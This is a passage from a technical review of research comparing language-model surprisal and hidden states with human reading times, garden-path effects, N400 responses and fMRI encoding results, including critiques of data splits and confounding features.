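- They removed rare words from the vocabulary and gave each of them the same small probability.

Each change made the fit to reading times worse, and with the smaller samples GPT-2 no longer had an advantage over human completions. Completions may therefore predict reading times poorly partly because researchers collect too few of them. This weakens the case for two kinds of prediction, but it doesn't explain why larger models match completions better and reading times worse.

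### What the fit says about encoded grammar

After the first few billion tokens of training, models keep learning information that n-grams don't contain, and the largest Pythia models come to outperform smaller ones on grammar tests. But their final probabilities fit times from ordinary reading less well. A good fit to reading times is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar as people have, especially since bigrams alone fit almost as well as the best neural checkpoints.

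The errors that grow with model size fall mainly on names, nouns and adjectives. This suggests that the decline comes more from facts and memorised phrases than from grammar, so it doesn't show that learning grammar makes a model less human-like. But Oh and Schuler also found that, on Natural Stories, larger OPT models increasingly underestimated the time people spent on words that complete a long grammatical dependency, such as a verb far from its subject.

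## Sentences built to separate model predictions from human responses

Ordinary text is a weak test of whether models and people respond to language in the same way, because most of its sentences are easy. The structures that people find hard are rare in stories and news articles, so a model's predictions can fit reading times well overall and still be badly wrong about those structures.

Models' predictions also mostly agree on ordinary sentences. For *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues randomly paired eight-word sentences from Reddit comments and asked people which they were more likely to encounter. Nine models, from a bigram model to GPT-2, tended to rate the same sentence in each pair as more likely, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. Sentences are more informative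 when the models' predictions differ, or when people have trouble that a model may not predict.

### Garden-path sentences

"The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" is a garden-path sentence, one that at first suggests the wrong structure. After "The hiker found the dog", readers usually assume that the hiker was looking for the dog. The word "was" shows that "the dog" is the subject of a new clause, as in "The hiker found that the dog was a delightful companion". People spend longer on "was" when "that" is left out, and this extra time is called the garden-path effect.

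If reading effort depends only on surprisal, the whole effect should come from "was" being less predictable without "that". Researchers can estimate from ordinary sentences how much each bit of surprisal slows readers down, and then calculate

predicted effect = (milliseconds per bit) × (surprisal without "that" − surprisal with "that")

Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that surprisal from recurrent models correctly predicted that people would slow down, but by far too little. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. One of the constructions tested was "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", where "fed" means "who was fed". People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it than when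 the sentence included "who was". GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

A word's surprisal combines how unexpected its grammatical role is with how unexpected the word itself is. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, measured the grammatical part separately. The grammatical part also rose where the ambiguity ended, but it still underestimated readers' difficulty.

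### Reading on and looking back

In self-paced reading, people can't look back at earlier words, so a single time has to reflect every kind of difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, instead showed people whole sentences and tracked their eyes. They analysed data from 368 native English speakers, who read Huang and colleagues' sentences mixed with 40 ordinary ones. For each word, they used four measures:

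- Forward reading time: the time spent on the word before moving on to a later one.
- Regressions out: how often people left the word by looking back.
- Regressive gaze duration: the time spent on the word before looking back.
- Regressive go-past time: the word's go-past duration, rereading included, in cases where the reader looked back.

The researchers calculated surprisal in 409 ways. The models included 152 Pythia checkpoints, 125 versions of one LSTM, and models designed to forget some of the context. For each combination of model and measure, they estimated the effect of surprisal from the ordinary sentences alone and used that estimate to predict the effect in the difficult sentences.

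The table shows the average garden-path effects for three constructions, along with the closest prediction from any of the models analysed in detail.

| Measure | "was": people | "was": closest model | Next word: people | Next word: closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

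"Was" stands for the word that ends the ambiguity in each sentence. People who looked back had already spent 51 milliseconds longer on that word, while the largest increase any model predicted was 6 milliseconds.

Surprisal therefore predicts roughly how much people slow down when they keep reading forward, but not how often they look back or how long they spend rereading. Self-paced reading had mixed these cases together. The same surprisals fit the forward reading times fairly well, so the large errors in the earlier studies don't mean that models' expectations are wrong throughout.

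The match for forward reading is less precise than the table suggests. The 95% interval for the 17-millisecond effect runs from 6 to 27, so a prediction half or one and a half times as large would also fit. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", forward reading of the next word slowed by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction. Sorting the data by what readers did next may also leave the easier cases in the forward group, because people who misread the structure were probably more likely to look back. These uncertainties are too small to explain the errors for rereading.

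### Other ways to calculate surprisal

Reading time might not increase linearly with surprisal. If very unexpected words slow readers disproportionately, a rate estimated from ordinary sentences would underpredict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues checked this by comparing words with similar surprisals in the two kinds of sentence. After words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, regressive go-past time on the next word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences, so no single function from GPT-2 surprisal to reading time could fit both.

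A linear relationship between surprisal and reading time could explain these effects only if surprisals were implausibly large. Even at 12.4 milliseconds per bit, an optimistic estimate, an effect of 584 milliseconds requires a surprisal difference of 47 bits. The model with this rate gave no word in the experiment a surprisal above 25 bits. Larger models with more training don't help, since they predicted smaller garden-path effects.

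These surprisals all came from the models' last layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues had found that earlier layers fit ordinary reading better, while later layers better fit slower responses such as those in the Maze task. Timkey and colleagues therefore expect early layers to improve the fit to forward reading times without closing the gap for rereading, but they did not test this prediction.

A further possibility is that models' predictions take more parses into account than people's do. In principle, a word's probability is an average over all the parses of the preceding words:

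p(word | context) = Σ p(word | parse, context) × p(parse | context)

Suppose that after "The hiker found the dog" the correct parse has a probability of 0.1 and the wrong parse has a probability of 0.9. The next word, "was", has a probability of 0.2 under the correct parse and 0.0001 under the wrong one. Its probability weighted across both parses is about 0.02, a surprisal of 5.6 bits. For a reader who has dropped the correct parse, its surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

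In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, which are trained to predict a sentence's parse along with its words. They varied the number of parses the models kept from 1 to 1,000. Limiting the number increased the garden-path effect, which was largest with 2 to 10 parses. Models that kept only one parsed so poorly that the critical word was almost equally unexpected in both versions of the sentence.

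All the predicted effects remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every correct parse by hand. The remaining error must come from the probability of the critical word given the wrong parse, which should be extremely low because the word is ungrammatical there. The fault could lie in these particular models as well as in surprisal theory. The fit to reading times for ordinary sentences improved up to about 25 parses, which is also evidence against a strict limit on parses.

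### Training a model on garden-path reading times

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, in which Ryo Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisals would match the self-paced reading times from Huang and colleagues. The training loss was the squared error in the predicted times plus a penalty for changing the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal. Without the penalty, the model could have increased that number by lowering surprisal everywhere except at the critical words.

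The sentences used to test the model shared no ambiguous verbs or critical words with the training sentences. The table shows how much of people's slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after the one that resolved the ambiguity.

| Sentence | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7 | 73 |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19 | 83 |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15 | 73 |

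Fine-tuning on one construction also helped with the others. After training only on sentences like the first, the model predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for sentences like the second, up from 9.6. Its fit to reading times for ordinary text improved too. It became worse at predicting text (its perplexity on one corpus rose from 53 to 80), but its BLiMP score fell only from 82% to 80%.

So some set of probabilities may explain garden-path effects in self-paced reading, even though those from existing models don't. But the fine-tuned model learned its probabilities from the reading times themselves, so they may encode the slowdown, whatever its cause, without reflecting what readers expected. Yoshida and colleagues recognise this problem and ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers may train a model in any way they like. One remedy they consider is to allow only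 models trained on about as much natural text as a person encounters.

### Sentences on which two models disagree

Linguists designed the garden-path sentences around known difficulties. Golan and colleagues instead searched for pairs of sentences that two models rank in opposite orders by probability. Whichever sentence people choose, at least one model's ranking must differ from theirs. The search can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test.

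Some of these controversial pairs came from natural text. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA favoured the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. Vernon Roche is a character in the *Witcher* video games, so GPT-2's error fits the view that language models have learned more names than most readers know.

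Golan and colleagues also created sentences by changing natural ones. Starting from a natural sentence n, the program replaced one word at a time to produce a sentence s that would

minimise log p(s | model A), while keeping log p(s | model B) ≥ log p(n | model B)

The program chose replacements from a vocabulary of 29,157 words and stopped when it found no more improvements. It then swapped the models' roles to produce a second sentence. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability but ELECTRA does not. With the roles reversed, the original sentence became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

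One hundred native English speakers, split into ten groups that each saw different pairs, judged the pairs and rated their confidence in each choice. Across all the pairs, with confidence ratings included, GPT-2 matched people best, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT. The multilingual transformer XLM and an LSTM came next, while a simpler recurrent network, the trigram model and the bigram model came last. Even GPT-2 predicted people's judgments significantly less well than other people's judgments did.

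On pairs of altered sentences, the n-gram models and the simple recurrent network agreed with people far less than half the time. In a controversial pair, exactly one of the two models agrees with each person's choice, so their scores always add up to 100%. A low score therefore means that people's choices usually matched the other model's, not that the model predicts worse than chance in general. The bigram model, for example, did quite well on the random pairs.

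People also compared altered sentences with the originals, and every model failed on some of these pairs. GPT-2 gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a slightly higher probability than "I always cover for him and make excuses", but all ten people chose the second. Across the 100 pairs where GPT-2 accepted the altered sentence and the bigram model rejected it, people favoured the altered sentence in only 22. GPT-2's probabilities are therefore not a reliable guide to whether people will accept a sentence as natural. Because the search was designed to find such failures, the results don't show how often GPT-2 would misjudge ordinary sentences.

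The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because all nine models date from 2020 or earlier. The transformers had also trained on different and mostly much larger collections of text than the others, so the comparison can't show that the transformer architecture itself made the difference. The scores of masked models also depend on how researchers calculate a sentence's probability. Golan and colleagues filled in the words in many random orders and averaged the results. A common alternative adds up each word's log-probability given all the other words. With that method, ELECTRA scored "Brezhnev ingenuity disembarking Acapulco methamphetamine arthropods unaccompanied Khrushchev" higher than "And diplomacy is more people to the place", while all 30 people who judged this pair chose the second sentence. The sentences were only eight words long, which left little room for grammatical relations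 between distant words.

### Agreement errors

People have more trouble with garden-path sentences than models predict. Subject-verb agreement can produce the opposite mismatch, because people accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty" much more often than transformers do. A model that has correctly identified "keys" as the subject gives "is" a high surprisal, which predicts a slowdown, but a reader who has taken "table" as the subject has no reason to slow down.

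On BLiMP's agreement pairs, GPT-2 was slightly less accurate than individual people, but many of those sentences have no misleading noun before the verb. When people notice an ungrammatical word, it can slow them down more than models' surprisals predict, as it does in the Maze task.

A model can therefore react too strongly to an agreement error that people overlook and too weakly to one they notice. To match people, it would have to make the same mistakes, so improving its grammar would not necessarily help.

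### Responses that need more than a word's probability

A model with probabilities closer to people's could in principle reproduce their agreement errors and their choices between sentences. Rereading is harder to explain this way, because the same surprisal must also explain forward reading. To predict the extra 313 milliseconds of go-past time, which includes rereading, at the critical word, GPT-2's difference in surprisal would have to be at least 11 times as large. At the rates estimated from ordinary sentences, a difference that large would also predict about 130 milliseconds of extra forward reading time, but people showed 17. Surprisal could explain both the go-past and forward reading times only if readers' own probabilities differed greatly between the times they looked back and the times they read on.

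Word probability may also not fully explain why some relative clauses are hard to read. People find "the bus driver who the kids followed" harder than "the bus driver who followed the kids". In self-paced reading, they slow down at "followed" in the first version, even though the verb is more predictable there. The usual explanation is that they have to retrieve "the bus driver" from memory when they reach the verb. Yoshida and colleagues tried to train GPT-2 to reproduce this slowdown as well, but the best version captured only 22% of it, and the training usually worsened the fit to ordinary text.

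The evidence that memory demands make the verb harder to read is mixed, however. In the eye-tracking data, people looked back more often at "the" and "kids", by 109% and 154%, but less often at "followed". Some of the slowdown in self-paced reading may therefore be a delayed response to the earlier words, which Yoshida and colleagues left out of their regression for this test. Even so, surprisal predicted much smaller increases in looking back at those earlier words, at most 36% and 24%.

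Rereading is thus the clearest case of a response that a word's probability can't fully explain. Timkey and colleagues suggest that it happens when readers can't fit a word into the sentence structure they have built, but their data don't show what readers do next. Readers may reparse the sentence, resolve a conflict between two interpretations or search their memory for the word that the verb belongs with.

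## Brain responses predicted from probabilities and from hidden states

Researchers predict recorded brain activity from a language model's surprisal, a single number per word, or from its hidden states, which may encode far more than how predictable the word was. In one set of brain recordings, larger models' surprisal predicted the activity less well, but their hidden states predicted it better.

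### The N400

Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response to a word. Part of this response is the N400, a negative voltage that appears roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word and peaks at about 400. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard first reported it in 1980, after comparing sensible sentences such as "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" with versions that ended in a word like "dog". The senseless endings produced a larger N400.

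As Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues explain in *Strong Prediction*, every word produces an N400, which is smaller for common words and for words that fit the context. Its size also correlates with the share of people who supply the word when completing the sentence, at 0.9 or more in some studies. But it hardly depends on what else could have come next. Most people expect "The bill was due at the end of the" to end with "month", yet "hour" produces about the same N400 there as an equally unlikely word does in a sentence with no obvious ending. Surprisal has the same property, since it depends only on the probability of the word that appears.

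Researchers disagree about whether the N400 reflects prediction or just similarity in meaning to the preceding words. In a 1984 experiment, "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird" both produced smaller N400s than the same sentences with "vehicle" in place of "bird". Whether the sentence was true made no difference, as the similarity account would predict. But similarity can't explain why, in a sentence about someone putting a tin can down the garbage disposal, "disposal" produced a much smaller N400 than "aluminum" did in its place, since "aluminum" is closer in meaning to "tin".

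To compare the two accounts, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues recorded N400s to the last words of sentences. They predicted the N400s from GPT-3's surprisal, the similarity between the last word's vector and those of the earlier words, people's completions of the sentences, and people's ratings of plausibility. Surprisal predicted the N400s best, and it could also explain the apparent effects of plausibility and similarity. This supports the prediction account, but GPT-3's probabilities depend partly on which words are related in meaning, so the result doesn't show that the brain makes no use of similarity.

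### Model quality and the N400

As language models get larger and better trained, they eventually fit reading times worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, tested whether the same is true of the N400. They calculated surprisals with Pythia models of different sizes at checkpoints throughout training, then used these surprisals in regressions on N400 data from nine earlier studies and reading times from four.

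| Human measure | Fit during the first 2 billion tokens | Effect of more training after that | Effect of a larger model after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Improves | Worse fit | Worse fit |
| N400 | Poor, with no change | Better fit | Better fit |

The N400 results are statistically stronger than the reading-time results, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less compared with about 0.03. Extra training improved the fit to the N400 more in larger models than in smaller ones.

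Michaelov and Bergen compared these changes with the models' scores on benchmarks. The models improved most at simple next-word prediction during the first 2 billion tokens, and later became better at producing text that made sense. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading time reflects surface statistics, while the N400 depends more on meaning. The poor early fit supports this, because at about that stage a model's predictions are most like those of a short n-gram model.

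However, the N400 and reading-time data also came from different kinds of sentences. In their earlier comparison of Pythia with Mamba and RWKV, Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models fitted four of six N400 datasets significantly better. Researchers had written the sentences in all six to vary how predictable a word was. More accurate models also provided a better fit to the one set of reading times for such sentences. The 2026 study includes the same six N400 datasets but omits that set of reading times, and its four reading-time datasets all come from ordinary text. Its results could therefore reflect the choice of sentences as much as the difference between the N400 and reading time. Recording both measures for the same sentences would separate these explanations.

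### Surprisal and fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used recordings from 78 people who listened to the Natural Stories, with one measurement every two seconds. Several words contribute to each measurement, so Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds:

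predictor at time t = Σ surprisal(wᵢ) × h(t − tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time of word wᵢ, and h describes how the blood response to a brief event rises and falls.

Across 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, surprisal from larger models predicted the brain recordings less accurately (p < 0.01). The regressions were fitted on about half the data and tested on held-out 30-second stretches. An earlier study of the same recordings with fewer models had found no trend.

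Lin and Schuler repeated the test on fMRI data that Francisco Pereira and colleagues had published in 2018, in which people read short passages one sentence at a time. Larger models again did worse (p < 0.05), but this evidence is weaker because the test used the surprisal of only the last word to predict the response to a whole sentence. The trend was also no longer significant after Lin and Schuler averaged the responses across people.

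The fMRI results resemble those for reading times, not those for the N400. Since fMRI and the N400 both measure brain activity, the difference can't simply be one between brain responses and behaviour. Timing doesn't explain it either. Michaelov and Levy argue that readers often have to plan their next eye movement before they have combined a word with its context. The N400 comes later, so it could reflect more of the context. But fMRI measures activity over several seconds, so if timing were the explanation, its results should resemble those for the N400.

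The choice of sentences fits all of these results better. On ordinary stories and passages, larger models are worse at predicting both reading times and blood oxygen. Lin and Schuler suspect that this is because large models predict rare words too well in both cases. Sentences written for N400 experiments usually test mainly whether the context makes a familiar word such as "sugar" likely, which a better model can estimate more accurately.

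Results differ even among ordinary texts. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that larger Chinese models predicted reading times better in one corpus, GECO. In two others, the fit peaked early in training and then declined. The models' surprisals moved away from n-gram statistics in all three. GECO was the only corpus of narrative text, but it also differed in other ways, so the cause is unclear.

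Lin and Schuler's regressions also included word length and position but not word frequency. Small models assign more probability to common words than larger models do, so some of the small models' better fit may come from frequency alone.

### Encoding models

An encoding model uses a language model's hidden states to predict brain activity. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They record people's brain responses to a set of sentences.
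2. They give the language model the same sentences and save the hidden states from one layer. If a recording covers several words, they add up or average those words' hidden states, or keep only the last.
3. They fit a linear regression from these hidden states to the recordings, using only part of the data.
4. They use the regression to predict the rest of the recordings and correlate the predictions with the actual values.
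5. They repeat this for every layer and usually report the best one.

fMRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and each voxel has its own regression:

predicted response = b + w · h

where h is the hidden state for a sentence, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. An encoding model is therefore much like a probe, except that it predicts a brain response instead of a grammatical label.

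GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. Pereira's data come from two experiments with 384 and 243 sentences, so each regression has more weights than sentences and can fit its training data perfectly without finding anything general. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising

Σ (actual response − predicted response)² + λ‖w‖²

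where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with this penalty, only the score on held-out data is informative, and only if those data are truly separate from the training data.

### The link to next-word prediction

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied this method to 43 models, from GloVe's fixed word vectors to GPT-2 XL. They used three datasets, limited to brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords:

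- Pereira's fMRI recordings of ten people reading passages.
- Recordings by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues from electrodes on the brain's surface, as five people read 52 sentences word by word.
- fMRI recordings by Idan Blank and colleagues of five people listening to eight stories.

GPT-2 XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% on the first two datasets and 32% on the third. GloVe did poorly on all three. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues found no such relation for the other language tasks they tested, and concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Models with random parameters also scored well above chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the architecture itself contributes to the match.

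The score of 100% means reaching a ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation possible with such noisy recordings. For Pereira's data the ceiling was 0.32, so a model with a perfect score explains only about 10% (0.32²) of the variation in the recordings. The correlation of 0.44 between next-word prediction and brain scores leaves about four-fifths of the variation in brain scores between models unexplained.

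These results seem to conflict with Lin and Schuler's finding that larger models did worse on the same Pereira data. But a large model can assign a word a less human-like probability and still encode the word's meaning in more detail. Larger models also usually have longer hidden states, which give the regression more predictors.

A high brain score doesn't show which information in the hidden states produced it, or that the brain predicts words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that models trained on next-word prediction may simply learn features of language that are also useful for describing brain responses.

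### Altering word order and content

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, investigated which features matter. They used GPT-2 XL and all 627 of Pereira's sentences. The brain recordings stayed the same, but the model received altered versions of what people had read. One original sentence was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". The alterations included:

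- Reversed word order: "pollen produce that plants local conserve to interest beekeeper's every in is it".
- Content words only: "it is beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen".
- Function words only: "in every to that".
- A paraphrase, another sentence from the same passage, or an unrelated sentence about mosquitoes.

If a kind of information helps the model's hidden states predict brain responses, removing it should make the predictions worse. Removing the meanings of the content words worsened the predictions much more than changing the word order or removing function words did.

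A regression trained on normal sentences might do badly on altered ones just because their hidden states differ from those it was trained on. Kauf and colleagues therefore also trained regressions on the altered sentences, and the pattern stayed largely the same. Alterations that lowered the brain score more also tended to change the hidden states more and make the words harder for GPT-2 to predict.

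This result resembles the findings on models trained with shuffled words, which keep most of the benefit of pre-training on tasks that depend mainly on content. Kauf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning BERT on shuffled sentences even improved its match with Pereira's data. But one fMRI response per sentence is a coarse measure, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain ignores word order. The result also depends on how the researchers split the sentences into training and test data.

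### Sentences from the same passage

Kauf et al. and Schrimpf et al. both chose test sentences at random, so other sentences from the same passage were usually in the training data. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Sentences in one passage also share a topic. A regression can therefore predict a response fairly well if its inputs identify the passage the sentence came from.

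In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using features that contain no words. Each passage has its own block of features, with one number per sentence, and the features of neighbouring sentences overlap. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in its passage's block, and zeros everywhere else. If the other three sentences are in the training data, the regression can estimate the response to this sentence from the responses to them.

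When the test sentences were chosen at random, these features predicted Pereira's recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. They accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When whole passages were held out, the features could not predict anything, because the regression was not trained on any of the test passages' blocks. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

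The random split may have affected Kauf and colleagues' results in particular. Content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" identify the passage even in reverse order, while function words don't. This could partly explain why content words mattered in their results.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) repeated Schrimpf and colleagues' main comparisons in a larger study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, holding out whole passages, sentences or stories. Left-to-right transformers no longer consistently matched brain responses better than other language models. With the two sets of fixed word vectors excluded, models that did well on one dataset no longer tended to do well on the others.

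The relation between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared among the 34 models that use context. If these models were independent, a test on one dataset would detect a true correlation of 0.44 more than 80% of the time. The tests detected no correlation in any of the three datasets, which is good evidence against one that strong in these data, although a weaker one could exist.

Schrimpf and colleagues had also represented each of Pereira's sentences by the hidden state of its last token, the full stop. This favours left-to-right models, since bidirectional models like BERT spread information about the whole sentence over all the tokens. With the last token, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51% of comparisons. When Hadidi and colleagues added up or averaged all the tokens' hidden states instead, left-to-right transformers did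 significantly better in fewer than 10%.

### Position, length and fixed word vectors

Even with a proper split, the fit need not come from anything that only a language model encodes. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much simpler features could explain. Writing R² for the share of variation explained in held-out data, they calculated

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(simple features + GPT-2) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT-2)

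Suppose that GPT-2 alone explains 4% of the variation, simple features alone explain 3%, and the two together explain 4.5%. GPT-2 then adds 1.5 points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for 1 − 1.5/4 = 62.5% of what GPT-2 explains.

The table shows the share of GPT-2 XL's fit that Feghhi and colleagues' features accounted for in Pereira's two experiments. Each row adds to the features in the rows above it.

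| Features | 384 sentences (%) | 243 sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the passage and number of words | 39 | 61 |
| + fixed vectors for the content words | 81 | 90 |
| + vectors for each word's sense, such as "mouse" the animal | 86 | 93 |
| + sentence structure | 90 | 98 |

They represented sentence structure by averaging GPT-2's hidden states over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. Acevedo and colleagues later used a similar method with DeepSeek-V3.

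The fixed word vectors in the table came from a transformer, and Feghhi and colleagues had replaced pronouns with the words they referred to. When they used GloVe vectors and left the pronouns in place, the shares were still 85% and 90%.

Position, length and fixed vectors explained 2.9% of the variation in the larger experiment and 4.8% in the smaller one. Adding GPT-2 XL raised these figures to 3.6% and 5.3%. When word senses and sentence structure were already included, GPT-2 XL added only 0.3 percentage points in the larger experiment and almost nothing in the smaller one.

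Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in all three datasets. Position and word rate (the number of words per recording) accounted for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's fit to Fedorenko's data. With GloVe added, they accounted for over 85% of its fit to Pereira's. GPT-2 XL significantly improved on these features in only about 3.4% of Pereira's voxels and 4.7% of Fedorenko's electrodes. The results were similar for RoBERTa, RWKV and Llama.

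In Blank's data, position and word rate accounted for nearly all of GPT-2 XL's fit. However, GPT-2 XL explained almost nothing in that dataset, and Hadidi and colleagues point out that the calculation is unstable when it divides by a number close to zero.

Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98% of the fit to brain responses of a GPT-2 XL with random parameters. This network still has position vectors, and a sentence's length can be estimated from the sum of its hidden states because each token adds a small positive amount on average. The good scores of untrained models are therefore not evidence that a transformer processes language as the brain does.

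Simple features account for most of the fit, but position itself may not cause the brain response. In Fedorenko's sentences, activity rises from word to word, probably because readers are building up the sentence's meaning. Both a position counter and a language model can predict that rise, and the calculation assigns all of the overlap to the counter. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain responds to position or to content that changes with position.

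The overlap also limits what these data can show about grammar. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of what the structure vectors explained in Pereira's data and about 55% of what GloVe explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to separating grammar from word meaning, which Kauf and colleagues set out to do.

None of these controls includes word frequency as a separate feature. GloVe vectors come from counts of which words occur together, so they probably reflect frequency to some extent, but neither study tested how much frequency contributes by itself.

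### Larger datasets

In a review of a preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' study, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) agrees that the random splits undermine Schrimpf and colleagues' main results, but warns against dismissing the whole field. Most studies of other datasets hold out continuous stretches of data or whole stories. In Hadidi and colleagues' own survey, only one of 28 such studies used random splits. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate and speech sounds.

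Nastase also argues that the three datasets are small and unusual. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found a relation between next-word prediction and brain fit in fMRI recordings of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth also found one in far fewer people, who each listened to five hours of stories. Long stories provide more varied language and more data for fitting regressions with thousands of weights. With little data, noise can obscure a large model's useful information, which gives simple features an advantage. Nastase adds that the selected brain areas respond strongly to all sentences, and that areas outside them may respond more to differences in meaning.

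Hadidi and colleagues accept several of these points. The preprint was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods*, but the published title has "can emerge". The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and describes the evidence from others as mixed but leaning towards a relation with next-word prediction.

Larger datasets need controls for position too. Antonello and colleagues found that brain responses changed systematically during the first 100 seconds of a story, and they removed those seconds from their test data. Few other studies have controlled for position, so it remains unclear how much of the fit in longer recordings would remain with all the controls applied together.

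Evidence on how the match between models and brain responses develops during training is also mixed. Caucheteux and King found that, as training continues, a model's fit to brain responses can stop tracking how well it predicts the next word. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that GPT-2 models matched Pereira's data well after training on only about as much text as a child encounters. But they used random splits of the data, and on such splits, features that contain no words can predict brain responses as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL.

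Other results suggest that the match involves more than position and length. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between hidden states and fMRI responses are specific to models trained on human language. The correlations also remain after the hidden states are reduced to fewer dimensions, so the number of predictors doesn't explain them.

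In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained some models to predict brain activity poorly while still performing well at language modelling, and compared them with similar models trained to predict it well. The first group did substantially worse on other language tasks. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with brain activity is important for language ability. But if the match depends mostly on the meanings of words, training a model to lose it could remove information about meaning that those tasks also need.
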